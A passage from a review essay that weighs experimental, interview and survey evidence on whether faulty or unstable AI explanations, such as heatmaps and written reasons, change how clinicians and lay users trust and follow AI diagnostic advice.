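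Faulty explanations can also cause harm that a measure of trust would not detect. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes experiments in which incorrect explanations made people's classifications less accurate, particularly those of non-experts. In one experiment, on architectural styles, people also did worse at the task afterwards, without the AI.

### A case where bad explanations did cost trust

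The best evidence on the other side comes from Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*. They recruited 327 people, of whom 286 gave valid data. Participants sorted 15 tweets into offensive and inoffensive, once alone and once with an AI that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The 3% version was the 97% one trained on reversed labels. The AI either gave no explanation, highlighted the four words in each tweet that had driven its answer, or highlighted four words picked at random.

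The table gives the average score on a trust questionnaire with 19 items, where higher means more trust.

| AI's accuracy | No explanation | Faithful words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that accuracy mattered most, and no version of a less accurate AI scored higher than any version of a more accurate one. But much of that contrast comes from the AI that was almost always wrong, which no hospital would buy. Without an explanation, trust fell by 0.4 when accuracy dropped from 97% to 76%. Replacing faithful words with random ones in the 76% version also lowered trust by 0.4, so a nonsensical explanation reduced trust in this fairly error-prone AI about as much as a 21-percentage-point drop in accuracy.

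Random words are an extreme case of low fidelity, but they also look senseless, so using them lowered fidelity and plausibility at the same time. No participant saw good explanations turn into bad ones. The result supports the idea that bad explanations reduce trust, but it is weaker evidence about unstable ones.

Behaviour again differed from stated trust. Participants said they trusted the 97%-accurate AI most when it gave no explanation, yet they were then least likely to replace a correct answer with the AI's wrong one. They did so in 6% of the possible cases without an explanation, 17% with random words and 36% with faithful ones. These percentages are based on few decisions, because an AI this accurate makes about one mistake in 15 tweets and each group had only about 32 people. Papenmeier and colleagues themselves call the measure ambiguous.

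*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review, cites a 2017 work as showing that robust explanations increase users' trust, which seems to support the claim more directly. But this is trust in the explanation, and Chu and colleagues' participants show that people can doubt an explanation and still accept the answer.

### Conflicting reasons for one answer

Since 2025, experiments have begun showing people several explanations of the same answer, which language models make easy to produce. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) tested the written equivalent of reopening a case and getting different reasons. Showing people several responses instead of one had no statistically significant effect on how they perceived the system. In interviews, people said they compared the responses to see whether they agreed, and some variation could make the system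 seem more knowledgeable. That may be fine for advice on a subjective matter, but a radiologist is unlikely to see it as a sign of knowledge when a system gives "right lower lobe" and then "both bases" for the same case.

Inconsistent explanations can also make people appropriately cautious. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, including wrong ones. Inconsistencies in the explanations could reduce that overreliance.

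In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Of the five groups of 25 people, one saw an argument for each answer, and another saw conflicting arguments for and against it. The first group judged 66.0% of the answers to be correct, and the second 57.3%.

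People accepted fewer answers after a two-sided argument than after a one-sided one, and the drop was larger for wrong answers. The reported accuracy figures imply that acceptance fell from about 58% to 47% for wrong answers and from 75% to 68% for right ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanations really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. That conclusion is too confident for a study with 25 people per group. Their main measure, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 43.9% with one-sided explanations and 40.9% with two-sided ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

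*AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which an AI's decision was right but its explanation was flawed. Most people did not doubt the decision and tried to make sense of the explanation instead. They were more likely to question the decision when a visual explanation contradicted a written one. In a tool that shows both a heatmap and written reasons, a conflict between the two on one screen may therefore affect people more than a change they would have to remember.

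### From mushrooms to radiographs

Wang and Yin warn that their results may not hold for people with real expertise or for high-stakes decisions, such as "doctors making life-or-death decisions". They also argue that because their changes were so obvious, subtler changes in practice are even less likely to affect how often people follow an AI. That is reasonable for similar users doing similar tasks, but lay users' responses to obvious changes don't show how experts would respond.

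Expertise could strengthen or weaken the effect of faulty explanations on trust. In the loan experiment, explanations lowered trust when they conflicted with what crowd workers knew. Physicians know far more about lungs than crowd workers know about loans, so a heatmap on the wrong organ should conflict more strongly with their knowledge. But a physician who can see the opacity herself needs the heatmap less and may ignore it.

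In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a set of four experiments, people adjusted their reliance to the quality of an AI's advice only when they learned the right answers. Without that feedback, an AI that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Wang and Yin gave no feedback, which may partly explain why their participants kept following the AI as before. Radiologists get feedback from biopsies and follow-up scans, but often late and not for every patient.

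The stakes in the lay experiments were tiny. Wang and Yin's participants could earn four cents for a correct answer. Papenmeier and colleagues cite a 1978 psychology experiment in which people complied with a request almost as readily when the reason for it was nonsense as when it was real. When complying had greater consequences, a real reason worked better than a nonsense one. Crowd workers may likewise accept random heatmaps because little is at stake, and a radiologist deciding whether to recommend a biopsy would probably look more closely.

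The sessions were also short, with a median of about 12 minutes in Wang and Yin's experiments, and the change came once, after an announcement. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites evidence that users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse, and that merely telling them about an update can help repair trust after failures. If a heatmap moves from the lung to the heart between two radiographs taken minutes apart, the radiologist has no update to explain the change and little reason to think the AI has become more accurate. The effect that favoured the AI in the mushroom experiment would probably be missing, so nothing would offset any dislike of the inconsistency.

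## Experiments with physicians reading images beside an AI

No published experiment appears to have given two groups of physicians the same AI findings, with stable explanations for one group and unstable explanations for the other. Reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of images under controlled conditions, have varied whether the AI's advice came with an explanation, the form of the explanation, and whether the advice was correct. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* used only correct advice and compared showing it with and without marks on the image. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* compared explainable and black-box output for lung nodules, as well as two kinds of introductory tutorial.

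These experiments show how much physicians' trust and decisions depend on an explanation's content, though they can't test the claim about instability directly. If physicians hardly react to a wrong explanation, it is harder to believe they would abandon a tool because its explanation changed.

### Boxes and comparison images

The most complete of these experiments is *Care to Explain?*, published in *Radiology* in 2024. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues recruited 220 physicians in the United States, of whom 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine. Most of them (166) were still in residency.

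Each physician read eight chest radiographs on a website. For each one, they read a short clinical history, opened the radiograph in a viewer, and then saw advice from a tool called ChestAId, which the website described as comparable to experts. ChestAId did not exist, and radiologists had written its advice and made its explanations. The advice was right for six cases and wrong for two, which were chosen at random. Physicians could accept the advice, edit it or reject it.

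Some physicians saw local explanations, which were boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the advice. The others saw global explanations, which showed the radiograph beside a typical example of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the tool had identified the two as similar.

| | Boxes (local) | Comparison image (global) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
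| Correct diagnoses when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on the advice when the AI was right | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on the advice when the AI was wrong | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the AI was right, physicians did better with boxes than with comparison images, and the difference was too large to be plausibly due to chance. It came mostly from a few cases. Given correct advice, 64% of physicians who saw a box diagnosed a rib fracture, compared with 46% of those who saw a comparison image. For a hiatus hernia, the figures were 97% and 80%. For a collapsed right lung, both groups reached 97%. A box probably helps most when the abnormality is easy to overlook.

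When the AI was wrong, both groups did very badly, and the small difference between them could easily be chance. Only a quarter of the readings were in this condition, so the experiment could also have missed a real effect. Each radiograph was randomly shown with right advice to some physicians and wrong advice to others, so the gap of 59 to 69 percentage points between the two conditions must come from the advice. It is unclear how much of the gap was harm from wrong advice and how much was help from right advice, because nobody diagnosed the cases without the AI.

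### Agreement per second

Prinster and colleagues also measured "simple trust", their term for how quickly a physician's final diagnosis aligned with or diverged from the AI's advice, in percentage of alignment per second. A physician who fully agrees after 10 seconds scores twice as high as one who fully agrees after 20. Quick rejection gives a large negative score, and slow decisions of either kind give scores near zero.

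Simple trust, which Prinster and colleagues describe as roughly "reliance without verification," was higher with boxes than with comparison images, both when the advice was right and when it was wrong. They warn that boxes may encourage undeserved trust. In RSNA's press release, Paul Yi, one of the senior researchers, also warned radiologists about relying too much on the computer.

The measure can't fully separate trust from speed. Physicians spent about a sixth less time on advice that came with a box, whether the advice was right or wrong. A box may be quicker to check than a second radiograph, so a careful physician could get a higher trust score without trusting the AI more. Accuracy on wrong advice was about the same in both groups, so the evidence that boxes created undeserved trust comes mostly from the four-second difference in time. There is much stronger evidence that physicians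 followed bad advice too often, but it applies to both kinds of explanation.

The form of the explanation affected physicians' decisions but had no clear effect on how useful they said the advice was or how confident they were in their diagnoses. Wang and Yin's loan experiments had the opposite pattern, with changes in crowd workers' stated trust but none in how often they followed the AI. A study that used only a questionnaire or only a count of decisions would have missed one of these effects.

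Part of the design comes fairly close to testing unstable explanations. ChestAId displayed a random confidence level between 65% and 94%, and the boxes were tighter when it was at least 80%. The same advice about the same radiograph therefore came with a tight box for some physicians and a loose one for others. The confidence level had no clear effect on how useful they found the advice. Radiologists did better with boxes than with comparison images only when confidence was low, and the other physicians only when it was high, so loose boxes evidently didn't deter the radiologists. The design is limited as a test of unstable explanations because the displayed confidence changed along with the box and no physician saw both versions of a case.

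### Reasons written by a language model

Written explanations give a physician more to check than a box drawn on the image. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations on 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist typed a diagnosis for each of 20 patients after reading a short description and looking at one or more CT or MRI images. The cases came from a series of diagnostic puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

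Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group worked without AI. The other three saw output from GPT-4, now an old model, each in a different format: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues did not correct any errors in the output.

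Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument were correct 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The gains from the single diagnosis and the ranked list were 5.0 and 2.5 points, and neither was statistically significant. The step-by-step group was also correct 7.2 points more often than the single-diagnosis group, although this difference was no longer significant at the 5% level after adjustment for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics.

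Part of the gain may have come from better diagnoses rather than better explanations, because asking GPT-4 for a different format also changed its answers. Its diagnosis was right in 80% of cases with the step-by-step format, 75% with the single diagnosis and 65% with the ranked list, counting only the first diagnosis listed. To make the comparison fairer, Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all formats were equally right or equally wrong. Radiologists were then correct 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasons, 95.8% with the ranked list and 89.6% with the single diagnosis, compared with 77.6% without AI. Step-by-step reasons no longer had a significant effect in these cases.

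Spitzer and colleagues point out that this restriction also removes the cases in which the AI could make the most difference. A regression on all the cases, adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, still favoured the step-by-step format. The experiment therefore gives some support for showing physicians detailed reasons, but the 12.2 points measure the combined effect of the diagnosis and explanation compared with no AI.

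The next table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 when GPT-4 was wrong.

| Format | Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | Diagnosis and explanation both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list (first diagnosis) | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step argument | No such cases | 30.4% |

*Medizinische Diagnosen*, a press release from LMU München, the university where several of the researchers work, credits step-by-step explanations with helping physicians recognise errors. They did help compared with the ranked list. But when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step argument 30.4% of the time and the single diagnosis 30.6% of the time, so the explanation seems not to have protected them.

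Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses somewhat more often when the explanation was also wrong. A faulty explanation may have made the wrong diagnosis look coherent, while a sound one may have exposed the mistake. These percentages depend on very few cases, since GPT-4 was wrong on four to seven of the 20 patients, depending on the format. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the correctness of the explanation had a limited effect on how often radiologists followed the advice, and that the correctness of the diagnosis mattered more.

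### Trust ratings for breast and skin images

Simple trust and agreement with the AI are measures of behaviour. The systematic review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* covers seven medical imaging studies of stated trust. Four found a positive association between explanations and trust, two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive. Some of the positive results come from asking physicians whether explanations increase their trust, which is weaker evidence than comparing their trust with and without explanations.

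Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, asked 28 clinicians, 17 of them radiologists, to classify breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians classified ten images without AI, then ten with each of four versions of an AI tool that was 81% accurate. The first version gave only a diagnosis, the second added the probability of each diagnosis, the third added the tumour's estimated location, and the fourth showed a location with areas of high and low confidence.

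None of the additions had a statistically significant effect on trust. Trust averaged about 3.0 on a five-point scale with only a diagnosis. Compared with that baseline, probabilities changed it by −0.05, the location by +0.06 and the confidence areas by −0.15. Accuracy was about 74% with the plain diagnosis, but 7.3 percentage points lower when the tool also marked the tumour's location and 6.8 points lower with confidence areas. Clinicians also found the tool harder to understand when it showed confidence areas.

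All 28 clinicians used the versions in the same order, so tiredness may explain some of the decline. With so few participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect on trust. Still, trust was about the same when clinicians saw no explanation, which is some evidence against the idea that explanations sustain their trust.

Ratings of trust in the tool's suggestions correlated strongly with agreement (0.85). Clinicians may have agreed with suggestions because they trusted them, or they may have called a suggestion trustworthy because it matched their own opinion.

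*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2023) reports a clearer effect of explanations on trust. In the study, 116 clinicians tried to distinguish melanomas from moles (nevi), first alone, then with an AI's diagnoses, and finally with its explanations as well. The AI looked for features that dermatologists use, such as black dots at the edge of a lesion, and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two melanoma features. Its explanations named the features and outlined them on the image.

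Adding the explanations raised trust by 17.5% and clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%, but hardly changed their accuracy. Balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and nevi equal weight, was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the AI's diagnoses alone and 73.2% with explanations added. Clinicians also agreed with the AI slightly more often after seeing its explanations. When the AI was wrong, their agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, although this could be due to chance. Because the explanations always came last, some of the extra trust may have come from familiarity with the tool.

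### Do clinicians trust reasons like their own?

Chanda and colleagues also tested whether clinicians trusted the AI more when its reasons matched theirs. In the first phase, each clinician had chosen features from a list to justify a diagnosis. The researchers compared these with the AI's features using the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared features divided by the combined length of the two lists. If the AI lists three features and the clinician lists two, with one in common, the overlap is 2 × 1/(3 + 2) = 0.4.

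When the clinician and the AI agreed on the diagnosis, the correlation between overlap and trust was 0.087 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.15), meaning that the two shared less than 1% of their variation. With trust ratings from the second phase, before the clinicians had seen any explanations, the correlation was −0.05. So the explanations probably had an effect, but a very small one.

The relationship was stronger for melanomas (0.23) and slightly negative for nevi (−0.10). For nevi, the AI's most common reason was "melanoma simulator", a mole that looks like a melanoma, and many clinicians disagreed with it. Chanda and colleagues suggest that people trust a tool less if it makes mistakes a person wouldn't make.

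Trust depended far more on whether the clinician agreed with the diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they did and 4.80 when they didn't. As with Rezaeian and colleagues' clinicians, a high trust rating may largely mean that the AI had reached the same conclusion as the clinician.

If an image is retaken and the AI's list of features changes, the list may overlap less with the dermatologist's own reasons. Going by these correlations, dermatologists would then lose a little trust for melanomas and none for nevi. But the correlations compare explanations of different lesions, so they don't measure how dermatologists react to seeing the list change for the same lesion.

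### A detector that finds nothing

Researchers can also test how much radiologists depend on an AI tool's output by observing how they react to a nearly useless one. Shi, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of a Sham-AI Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection*, built a sham detector as a placebo for trials of AI. It missed every patient who had an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that can burst and cause severe bleeding in the brain, but its false alarm rate was similar to a real detector's.

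The study included 28 radiologists from seven Chinese hospitals and scans from 300 patients, 50 of whom had aneurysms. The radiologists read half the scans with the real detector and half with the sham. After a break, they read them again with the detectors swapped. Shi and colleagues also compared both conditions with how the radiologists performed without a detector.

The 28 radiologists made 1,400 readings of the patients with aneurysms. Reading alone, they were right in 823, or 58.8%. After seeing the sham detector's suggestions, they changed 44 correct readings to wrong ones and seven wrong readings to correct ones, which left 786 correct, or 56.1%. Their sensitivity was 20.7 percentage points higher with the real detector than with the sham.

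Shi and colleagues conclude that the sham did not compromise the radiologists' performance, by which they mean that the loss was "noninferior", or smaller than a margin of 5 percentage points. But the confidence interval for the change in sensitivity, −3.8 to −1.4 points, excludes zero, so the sham probably did make the radiologists slightly worse, though by much less than one might fear from a tool that never found an aneurysm.

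The claim that the sham's heatmaps did no harm should also be treated with care, because Shi and colleagues varied whether the detector's suggestions were right, and their experiment can't separate the effect of a misleading heatmap from that of a false finding. *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger trial with the two detectors, planned for 6,450 patients at 25 hospitals. The software in this trial shows the three-dimensional coordinates of only those suspected aneurysms that the radiologist hasn't already marked.

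The reading order in that trial may protect radiologists from bad advice, because a junior radiologist first looks for aneurysms without AI and records the position of any she finds. The physicians who used ChestAId had looked at the radiograph but hadn't recorded a diagnosis when the advice appeared. They also received a complete diagnosis from a tool that was usually right. These differences may explain why they followed wrong advice more readily than radiologists followed the sham.

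### Explanations of a biased model

Explanations should also, in principle, help clinicians notice when a tool makes systematic errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether image-based explanations helped clinicians when a model was systematically biased. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital clinicians, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to AI predictions with explanations and 231 to predictions without them. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. They read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and assessed each for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

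Patient Safety Learning's summary, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), reports that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4% from baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions and explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw a biased model's predictions, and explanations did not reduce this drop.

Explanations therefore failed at one of the purposes people most often give for them. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says that clinicians need better tools for understanding why a model makes a decision. The participants were generalists, and radiologists might be better at recognising that a heatmap highlights the wrong structure.

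More stable heatmaps would not have solved this problem, because they don't make it easier for clinicians to recognise that the highlighted area is irrelevant, like the metal token in Zech and colleagues' radiographs.

### From wrong explanations to unstable ones

These experiments give some evidence that physicians seldom trust a prediction less when its explanation is wrong. Radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment followed wrong diagnoses no less often when the explanations were wrong too, and a biased model misled clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment despite its explanations. If wrong explanations don't reduce physicians' trust, unstable ones may not either.

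By contrast, other results indicate that wrong explanations can affect both decisions and trust, at least when readers recognise the error or act on it. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compares written and visual explanations, found that people performed worse when the AI was right but its explanation contained many errors. They were also more easily misled by a wrong AI when its explanation was correct. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of AI for cancer staging, reports that one type of explanation raised radiologists' confidence in the AI when it matched what they saw and lowered that confidence when it exposed an error.

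It is also uncertain whether findings about wrong explanations apply to unstable ones, because an unstable explanation can look right. Suppose ChestAId had drawn a sensible box around our patient's pneumonia, but would have drawn it around the heart if a technician had repeated the radiograph. A physician who saw only the first image would have trusted the box as much as a stable one.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans alone, then with an AI's prediction, then with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heatmap added, but the heatmap's contribution was not statistically significant. SmoothGrad's maps can differ from run to run, but the surgeons would not have seen this from a single map per scan.

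Zhang and colleagues' reader test didn't involve heatmaps, so we still don't know how physicians react to a heatmap that visibly changes. A change might be easier to notice than an error, because a physician only has to see or remember both versions to notice that a box has moved. To recognise that it is in the wrong place, she has to know where the disease is, and she may be using the AI because she isn't sure. Physicians who miss wrong explanations could therefore still object to unstable ones, particularly if the two images are side by side.

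Dermatologists who are used to colleagues giving different reasons might find it unremarkable when an AI's explanation changes. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the features that two clinicians listed for the same skin lesion had an average overlap of only 0.28, and the AI's overlap with the clinicians was almost the same, at 0.27. Dermatologists might be less forgiving, though, if one colleague gave a different reason each time they asked.

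## Interviews, surveys and the record of deployed devices

If unstable explanations drove clinicians away from AI tools, some clinicians should mention it when researchers ask what makes them trust or refuse a tool. Their answers can't establish causes, but may reveal problems that no experimenter thought to test. Researchers should also check what the tools on the market display, because an unstable explanation can put off a radiologist only if her software shows one.

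### Where the consistency criterion came from

An early interview study, *What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019), produced a stability requirement. The researchers interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. They then proposed three criteria for judging explanations, one of which is consistency. An explanation should visibly change when the model's prediction changes, and it should change only for clinically relevant reasons, not because developers designed the system differently. Tonekaboni and colleagues write that explanations which fail either requirement "negatively impact the trust of clinicians".

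Bench tests have since found the faults that both parts describe. The commercial prototype that Zhang and colleagues attacked fails the first part, because its heatmaps stayed the same while its predictions got worse. A network whose heatmaps move after retraining fails the second part, at least if it still uses the same evidence.

The clinicians probably did not ask for consistent explanations. The appendix lists seven additional interview questions, on topics such as the model's confidence, the measurements behind a prediction and examples of similar patients. None of the questions is about explanations that change, and none of the clinicians mentions them in their published remarks. Tonekaboni and colleagues support the other two criteria with what they heard in the interviews, but for consistency they cite technical papers, including the sanity checks by Adebayo and colleagues. The statement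 about trust therefore looks like the researchers' own inference. Clinicians may still care about consistency, but nobody seems to have asked them about it.

The interviews also concerned tools that don't use images. The intensive care clinicians imagined a tool that predicts cardiac arrest from vital signs and updates its risk score every few minutes. A good explanation of that score would change often because the patient's condition does, so a clinician would have trouble telling a faulty change in the explanation from one that reflects the patient's condition. The emergency clinicians imagined a tool that ranks patients by urgency.

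The clinicians said they wanted to know which features lay behind a prediction so that they could compare them with their own judgement. Their continued use of the tool depended on whether it kept being right about their own patients. One senior clinician assumed that if something was on a computer, "somebody had already figured it out". A user who assumes this may never examine an explanation closely enough to notice that it has changed.

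### Plausibility and certainty

*Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals* (Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues, 2023) describes a year-long study of the design of an AI tool in a neurological intensive care unit in Zurich. The tool predicts delayed cerebral ischaemia, a loss of blood supply to the brain that can follow a burst aneurysm. The study involved 112 clinicians and developers and combined a survey, a focus group and 11 interviews.

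The developers wanted clinicians to understand the model, so they displayed Shapley values, which estimate how much each measurement raised or lowered the risk score. Clinicians found these unhelpful. "I am not a mathematician," said one attending physician, who needed to know whether the results made sense clinically. Clinicians checked the score against the patient's history, scans and physical symptoms, and could trust it if it fitted, even without knowing how the model had reached it.

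One of their complaints is almost the opposite of the claim about instability. Another attending physician said that the tool is hard to trust when a biomarker "pops up again and again" without support in the medical literature. The example was creatinine, which doctors measure in the blood to check the kidneys. Seeing the same reason repeatedly made the physician more suspicious because it seemed implausible. The physician added that if the machine were right, doctors would have discovered a new biomarker.

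Elangovan and Ting cite this study as evidence that clinicians need trustworthy explanations before they will adopt AI. The study's introduction calls explainability the number one requirement for trust between clinicians and AI, but its findings support a narrower conclusion, that clinicians want results they can reconcile with what they already know.

Surgeons were similarly unimpressed by heatmaps. *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (Khan, Adams and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 47 neurosurgeons about a tool that outlines anatomical structures during pituitary surgery. Each surgeon saw the same still image from an operation, with five different additions to the outlines. The table gives average ratings, where higher is better.

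| Addition to the AI's outlines | Overall satisfaction | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty map: colours show how sure the AI is of each area | 4.18 | 3.96 |
| Certainty score: a percentage for each structure | 4.08 | 3.85 |
| Similarity score: how closely the view matches the training images | 3.80 | 3.70 |
| Nearest neighbours: two similar training images | 3.68 | 3.49 |
| Heatmap | 3.62 | 3.38 |

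The heatmap scored significantly lower than both certainty displays, but its small difference from the two similarity displays could be due to chance. When the surgeons ranked the options, they did not reliably prefer the heatmap to the outlines alone. One objected that it showed where the AI was looking "but not whether it's confident about its predictions". Others found that it emphasised obvious boundaries and neglected the transitional areas where a surgeon can do the most damage.

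Instability can't explain these ratings, because Khan and colleagues drew the displays by hand as illustrations and each surgeon saw only one picture of each kind. If surgeons don't find even a still heatmap very useful, they may not care much when it moves. Changes in a certainty display might bother them more. If the certainty of an artery outline in live video fell from 90% to 60% and recovered within a second, the change would be hard to ignore, and a surgeon might reasonably stop drilling.

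*Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a synthesis of interview studies, reports that explainability matters to clinicians particularly when they disagree with the AI. "How does it know?" asked one frustrated participant. Suppose a radiologist sees clear lungs on our patient's radiograph, but the tool returns "pneumonia, 0.82". She will probably study the heatmap more carefully than if she had seen an opacity herself. If she then finds that the heatmap highlighted a different area on the first, tilted radiograph, she has one more reason to overrule the tool, which may well be wrong.

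### Why radiologists use or refuse AI tools

Radiologists who work with AI often complain about its answers. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists about a tool that looks for bleeding in the brain. Only 12 thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and 21 agreed that the tool correctly identified most haemorrhages. Thirty-three trusted its output when it agreed with their own reading, but only two trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Trust also depended heavily on agreement in the experiments with breast and skin images. If radiologists trust a tool only when it agrees with them, it can hardly correct their mistakes, however stable its explanations are.

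Accuracy is also a concern in other studies. In *Radiologists’ Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening* (2025), 17 radiologists rated their confidence in AI as a companion reader at an average of 5.4 out of 10, and those interviewed wanted more evidence before trusting it with primary diagnosis. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* cites a workshop at which 60% of radiologists named accuracy and reliability as major barriers.

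Other barriers have little to do with the AI's output. *Artificial Intelligence Integration in Radiology in Saudi Arabia* (Alamoudi and Abdallah, 2026) found that the main obstacles were cost, limited digital infrastructure, insufficient training and a lack of technical expertise. A department that can't afford a tool or connect it to its image archive never gets to judge its heatmaps.

There is less evidence on why radiologists stop using a tool they already have. *Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap*, a review of Italian studies, describes a 2024 survey of 232 radiologists in Lombardy, of whom 36.2% used AI daily. Among users, 30% found AI decisive and 27% found it ineffective. Those who found it ineffective may be the most likely to stop using it, but a more stable explanation would not help them if the tool contributes nothing to their diagnoses.

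AI attracts radiologists mostly through its expected benefits. *AI Adoption, Adaptation, and Workforce Sustainability in Medical Imaging*, a systematic review of 69 articles, found that 41 identified perceived benefits as an important precursor of adoption and 28 centred on trust. These figures count articles, so they reflect what researchers chose to study as well as what influenced radiologists. Participants in *Anticipating Moral and Economic Considerations, Opportunities, and Potential Frictions for AI* thought trust would grow as radiologists watched models perform well, much as the Toronto clinicians had said.

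AI is already common in radiation oncology, a neighbouring field, at least for drawing outlines on scans automatically. In *Real‐world implementation patterns and perceptions of artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (2026), 85% of the 80 respondents already used AI, mainly for this task. The sample came from engaged professionals, so 85% is probably too high for the field as a whole. Users can check an outline directly against the scan, so they may have less need for an explanation.

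Clinicians rank explanations higher when researchers ask about them directly. All 57 acute care clinicians who rated transparency in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026) called it important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases their trust. But few people would tell a researcher that transparency doesn't matter. Among the 22 respondents who had used AI, the most commonly named barriers to adoption were insufficient training and lack of trust in its recommendations, with 12 mentions each.

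Unstable explanations are not among these leading complaints. The surveys therefore give little support to the idea that instability is a main reason for refusing AI, but they can't rule it out as a contributing one. A radiologist frustrated by inconsistent heatmaps might choose "reliability" or "lack of trust" from a list of barriers, and the researchers wouldn't know the specific reason. Even a small contribution could matter if, as *From resistance to reliance* (2026) states in its introduction, trust strongly predicts whether people adopt a technology.

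### What cleared devices show

A simpler possible reason for the lack of complaints is that many radiologists are not shown any explanations. *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) reviewed the public summaries of 104 AI products that the FDA cleared between January 2016 and October 2023 to help interpret medical images.

Triage tools made up 59% of these products. They flag suspicious scans so that a radiologist reads them sooner, but they do not mark where the problem is. All 14 products for bleeding in the brain were triage tools. Another 19% were detection tools, which place marks on the image. The rest gave a diagnosis or a suspicion score, combined detection with diagnosis, or interpreted the image without a clinician.

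Most of the products gave no explanation. Those that did usually showed a location, for example with a box or a heatmap. Five products described findings in words, such as calling a lesion "round", five gave measurements, and one retrieved similar past cases. The second premise of the argument about trust therefore fails for most of the products, because clinicians can't encounter unstable explanations in a tool that provides none.

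The count doesn't measure how often radiologists use each product. A few popular detection tools could put more marks in front of them than dozens of rarely used triage tools. The count also ends in October 2023, so it misses three years of new products.

McNamara and colleagues count a box drawn on an image as a form of explanation, but in a detection tool the box is also the finding. If the tool boxes a lung nodule on one scan and a rib on the repeat scan, it has reported two different findings. A radiologist who then trusts the tool less is justifiably reacting to an unstable prediction.

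The summaries describe products at the time of clearance, so they can't show how explanations behave in hospitals or what clinicians think of them. McNamara and colleagues do mention one official warning about everyday use. The FDA wrote to remind health care providers that triage tools for blocked arteries in the brain are not diagnostic and can't rule out a blockage. The danger was that clinicians would rely too much on the output.

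### Whether the rules require explanations

Elangovan and Ting write that recent FDA guidance "requires explainability proportional to clinical risk". If that were true, vendors could not simply remove an unstable heatmap, and the heatmap's stability would matter to regulators regardless of what clinicians thought of it.

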